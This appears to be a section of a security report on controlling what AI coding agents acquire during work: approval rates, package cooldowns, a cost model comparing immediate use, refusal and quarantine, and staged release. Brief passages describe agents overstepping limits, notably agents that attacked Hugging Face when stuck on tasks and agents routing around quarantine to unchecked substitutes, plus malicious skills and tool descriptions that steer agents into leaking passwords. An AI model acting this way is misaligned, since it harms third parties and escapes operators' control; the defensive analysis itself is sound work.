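Anthropic has reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve about 93 per cent of permission requests. It also reported in 2025 that sandboxing cut requests by 84 per cent among its own staff, which would reduce 50 requests a day to eight. Both figures come from the company that sells the agent.

A high approval rate doesn't show that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a user who approves everything is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Researchers could test users' care better by planting harmful requests among ordinary ones and measuring how often users reject them.

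Quarantine should need fewer decisions, since the operator decides once per resource rather than once per action, but each decision takes longer. In Liu and colleagues' study, researchers spent 15 to 30 minutes reviewing each skill, which would cost $15 to $30 at $60 an hour.

Setting up the controls also takes time. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on a survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Forty per cent said it takes up to three days of engineering time to set up and maintain authentication for a typical agent, 27 per cent said four days or more, and the rest didn't know. Fifty-three per cent also said their organisations use human approval for an agent's most sensitive actions.

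### Delay

The best evidence on delay concerns cooldowns on new versions of software packages. The security engineer William Woodruff examined ten attacks on packages in 2025. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that eight had windows of opportunity shorter than a week, so a seven-day cooldown would have stopped them. A 14-day cooldown would have stopped all but one, according to a passage quoted in *On dependency cooldowns* (2025), whose author doubts that waiting is a real solution.

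Shorter waits would have stopped some of the best-known attacks. In March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript package with over 100 million downloads a week. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) reports that these versions were gone within three hours. Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* estimates that a 12-hour wait would have blocked both this attack and the s1ngularity attack, which lasted about four hours. InfoQ's *GitHub Introduces Default "Cooldown" Policy for Dependabot Version Updates* (2026) describes an earlier case in which the compromised packages were available for roughly two hours.

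These counts leave out attacks that nobody has discovered. Relying on them also means assuming that discovery would take no longer if everybody waited. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait rely on others to install the release first and suffer the consequences. It proposes that the package index hold every new release for a few days before anyone can install it. Automated scanners could still examine releases during either kind of wait, so discovery wouldn't depend entirely on victims.

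The main drawback of waiting is that security fixes arrive late. Semgrep's *Your Window of Exposure is the Attacker's Window of Opportunity* recommends waiting a day or two but acknowledges that the delayed version may be a critical fix. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates, now waits three days before proposing an ordinary update but proposes security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). A release that fixes a flaw but isn't labelled a security update would still have to wait.

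None of these analyses measures how much harm late fixes cause. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that associated outdated packages with greater security risk. But that research covered packages that were outdated for any reason, often for much longer than a week.

Most users who chose a delay chose one longer than GitHub's default. Tanaka and colleagues found that 64 per cent of those who set a general delay picked seven days. However, only 135 of the 1,462 popular projects they studied had adopted a cooldown while it was optional, which is a good argument for a default.

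Agents have particular reason to wait. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes a coding agent that decided to update the package versions in an experimental project. The update installed a compromised version of LiteLLM, and its malware ran. The company noticed only because of an unusual load on the system.

But a week's delay can disrupt an agent's work much more than a developer's, because the agent's whole job may take an hour. An agent can usually install an older version of a package and carry on, but a new email account or a rented machine has no older version, so quarantining either for a week would amount to refusing it.

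### How much access agents already have

Quarantine can only limit what an agent gains after it starts work. An agent that starts with all of its user's permissions may be able to do serious damage without acquiring anything. In Baron's survey, 74 per cent of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, though most of them agreed only "somewhat". About half said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system, and only 18 per cent said an agent's access typically depends on its own permissions.

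These are opinions rather than measurements of permissions, and 18 per cent of the respondents reported no use of agents. Aembit, which sells access controls for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

Another vendor, Token Security, commissioned a second survey from the same body. It found that 65 per cent of organisations had experienced an incident involving agents in the previous year, and that 35 per cent had suffered financial losses as a result (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Neither survey shows how often a newly acquired resource turns out to be harmful, which an operator would need to know to decide whether quarantine is worthwhile.

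### Comparing three policies

An operator can let an agent use each new resource immediately, refuse it, or quarantine it until a check is complete. The expected costs per resource are:

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Immediate use | *pL* |
| Refusal | (1 − *p*)*V* |
| Quarantine | *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)(*D* + *fV*) + *k* |

Here *p* is the chance that the resource causes harm if the agent uses it, *L* is the resulting loss and *V* is the value of a good resource. The check has a detection rate *d*, a false-alarm rate *f* and a cost *k*, and *D* is the value lost by delaying a good resource.

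Using a resource immediately costs money only if the resource is harmful, and refusing it costs money only if it would have been useful. Quarantine costs money in three ways: the check misses some harmful resources, good resources arrive late or not at all, and the operator pays for every check.

Suppose *L* is $50,000, *V* is $200, *d* is 0.8, *f* is 0.05, *D* is $20 and *k* is $5. These values are only illustrative. A $5 check has to be mostly automatic, with a person looking at a small share of the resources. The expected cost of quarantine is then:

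*p* × 0.2 × 50,000 + (1 − *p*)(20 + 0.05 × 200) + 5 = 35 + 9,970*p*

Immediate use costs the same as quarantine when 50,000*p* = 35 + 9,970*p*, which gives *p* = 35/40,030, or about 0.09 per cent. Refusal costs the same as quarantine when 200 − 200*p* = 35 + 9,970*p*, which gives *p* = 165/10,170, or about 1.6 per cent. Quarantine is the cheapest option when *p* is between these two values.

| Chance of harm | Immediate use | Refusal | Quarantine | Cheapest |
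|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $5 | $200 | $36 | Immediate use |
| 0.16% | $80 | $200 | $51 | Quarantine |
| 1% | $500 | $198 | $135 | Quarantine |
| 12% | $6,000 | $176 | $1,231 | Refusal |

The 0.16 per cent is the share of skills confirmed as malicious in the search of 98,380, and the 12 per cent is Koi Security's figure for ClawHub in February 2026. On these values, an operator should have quarantined new skills in general but refused skills from ClawHub at that time. The conclusion about new skills in general is fairly fragile, because immediate use would be the better choice if the true rate were half as high. The chance of harm also includes misuse of a genuine resource, as with the key at PocketOS, so the share of malicious resources may underestimate it.

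A longer delay narrows the range in which quarantine is worthwhile:

| Cost of delay | Quarantine is cheapest when the chance of harm is |
|---|---|
| $20 | 0.09–1.6% |
| $60 | 0.19–1.2% |
| $100 | 0.29–0.84% |
| $145 or more | Never |

A delay that costs $145 uses up most of the $200 that a good resource is worth, so the operator should use resources with less than a 0.4 per cent chance of harm and refuse the rest. A check that takes minutes may therefore be worthwhile for an agent in a hurry even if a more accurate one that takes days is not.

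### What the comparison leaves out

The formulas treat each resource separately, but one cause can make many resources harmful at once. Suppose an operator's agents use 1,000 resources immediately, each with a 0.16 per cent chance of causing a $50,000 loss. The expected total loss is $80,000. If the risks are independent, the operator will probably face a few separate losses. If all the resources depend on the same package, there is a 0.16 per cent chance of losing $50 million and no loss otherwise. The expected loss is still $80,000, but few small companies could survive losing $50 million. Checking also does less to spread the risk, because a scanner that misses the flaw once will probably miss it every time.

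Harm can also spread from one resource to the next. The security firm StepSecurity describes a five-day campaign in March 2026 in which attackers compromised widely used components, including LiteLLM, and used the credentials they stole to compromise others. The firm counted 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organisations in the victim data. It also counted 56 attacks on trusted components in a year, 50 of them since February. StepSecurity sells protection against such attacks, but if the increase is even roughly right, an estimate of *p* based on last year's data would be too low.

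The loss may also be far larger than $50,000. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Software supply chain report* analyses more than 400 incidents and describes damage of six, seven or eight figures. Most organisations don't disclose their losses, and those that do may have suffered unusually large ones, so these figures don't give a reliable average. With *L* at $1 million and the other values unchanged, refusal becomes cheaper than quarantine above a 0.08 per cent chance of harm. Skills with a 0.16 per cent chance would then cost $355 each to quarantine and $200 to refuse.

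If nobody can put a limit on the loss, nobody can reliably estimate the expected cost. An operator could instead decide on the largest loss it can accept and refuse any resource that might cause a larger one. The calculation should include losses to others. The July break-in, for example, harmed Hugging Face, although OpenAI ran the agents.

Holding or refusing a resource may also lead the agent to look for another one. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* warns that developers learn to get around controls that slow them down, though Sonatype sells an alternative to cooldowns. Agents may do the same. Many of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had tasks they couldn't complete, but they weren't waiting for anyone's approval, so the attack isn't direct evidence of how agents respond to waiting.

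Even a small chance that quarantine leads the agent to find an unchecked substitute could change the decision. Suppose this happens in 1 per cent of quarantines, and 10 per cent of those substitutes cause a $50,000 loss. This adds an average of $50 to the cost of each quarantine. At a 0.16 per cent chance of harm, quarantine would then cost $101 instead of $51, compared with $80 for immediate use. The operator can reduce the extra cost by blocking other routes, telling the agent when to expect a decision and giving it useful work in the meantime.

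### Releasing a resource in stages

Graded release lets the agent use a resource within narrow limits, which widen as evidence accumulates. The agent can start some of its work, so delay does less harm, and the limits reduce the possible loss.

Suppose the first stage limits any loss to $1,000 and reduces the cost of delay from $20 to $5. A harmful resource may cause up to $1,000 in damage during the trial, and another $50,000 if the check misses it. At a 0.16 per cent chance of harm, the expected cost is:

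0.0016 × (1,000 + 0.2 × 50,000) + 0.9984 × (5 + 10) + 5 = about $38

This compares with $51 for a full quarantine. The advantage disappears if the first stage allows a large loss, so the limits have to suit the resource. The shop might use these:

| Resource | First stage | Second stage | Remaining danger in the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database key | Read invented customer records for an hour | Read the real records the task needs | The key may have rights nobody noticed |
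| Email account | Write only to the shop's owner | Write to ten customers a day | Incoming mail may contain hostile instructions |
| Rented machine | Spend $5, with one approved network route | Spend more and reach more services | The agent may misuse the approved route |
| Software package | Install in a sandbox with installation scripts switched off | Use it on the live website | The package's ordinary code may be harmful |

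Read-only access is a sensible first stage when the main danger is that the agent will change or delete something. With customer records, reading may be the most harmful thing the agent can do, so the shop starts the agent on made-up records. Tool descriptions can also cause harm when the agent reads them, so a reviewer should check them before the first stage.

Restricting a resource can sometimes replace the delay. Semgrep says ignoring installation scripts would have prevented most of the major package attacks of 2025, including the self-spreading Shai-Hulud worm. Some packages don't work without their scripts, but an operator can allow those packages individually.

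SafeHarness has most of the mechanisms needed to release resources in stages. It sorts tools into five tiers: read-only, write, execute, network and destructive. Each tool needs a token that expires after a set time and a set number of uses. When the system detects an attack, it withdraws the most dangerous tier, and further attacks can leave the agent with only read-only tools. After a run of safe actions, perhaps five, it restores one tier.

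Lin and colleagues start agents with every tier available and reduce access after trouble. For a new resource, an operator could instead start at read-only and gradually allow more access. Their tests don't show how well that would work, and five safe actions would be weak evidence that a resource has no hidden trigger. The operator should probably require a further check as well as good behaviour before allowing anything irreversible.

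Small budgets need an overall limit, because an agent that can open accounts freely could otherwise keep adding to the total. Permissions should also expire by default, so that nobody has to remember to withdraw them when a job ends. In Baron's survey, 32 per cent of respondents chose short-lived access for each task as one of the capabilities that would most help them use more agents safely.

Supervision should continue even at the last stage. Li and colleagues give the example of a skill whose code sends an email and whose instructions specify what the agent writes. A harmless version uses a fixed template, while a malicious one has the agent copy a password from its context into the email. Both versions have the same code and interface, so checking only those can't distinguish them. Checking each message before it is sent might, because the password is in the text by then.
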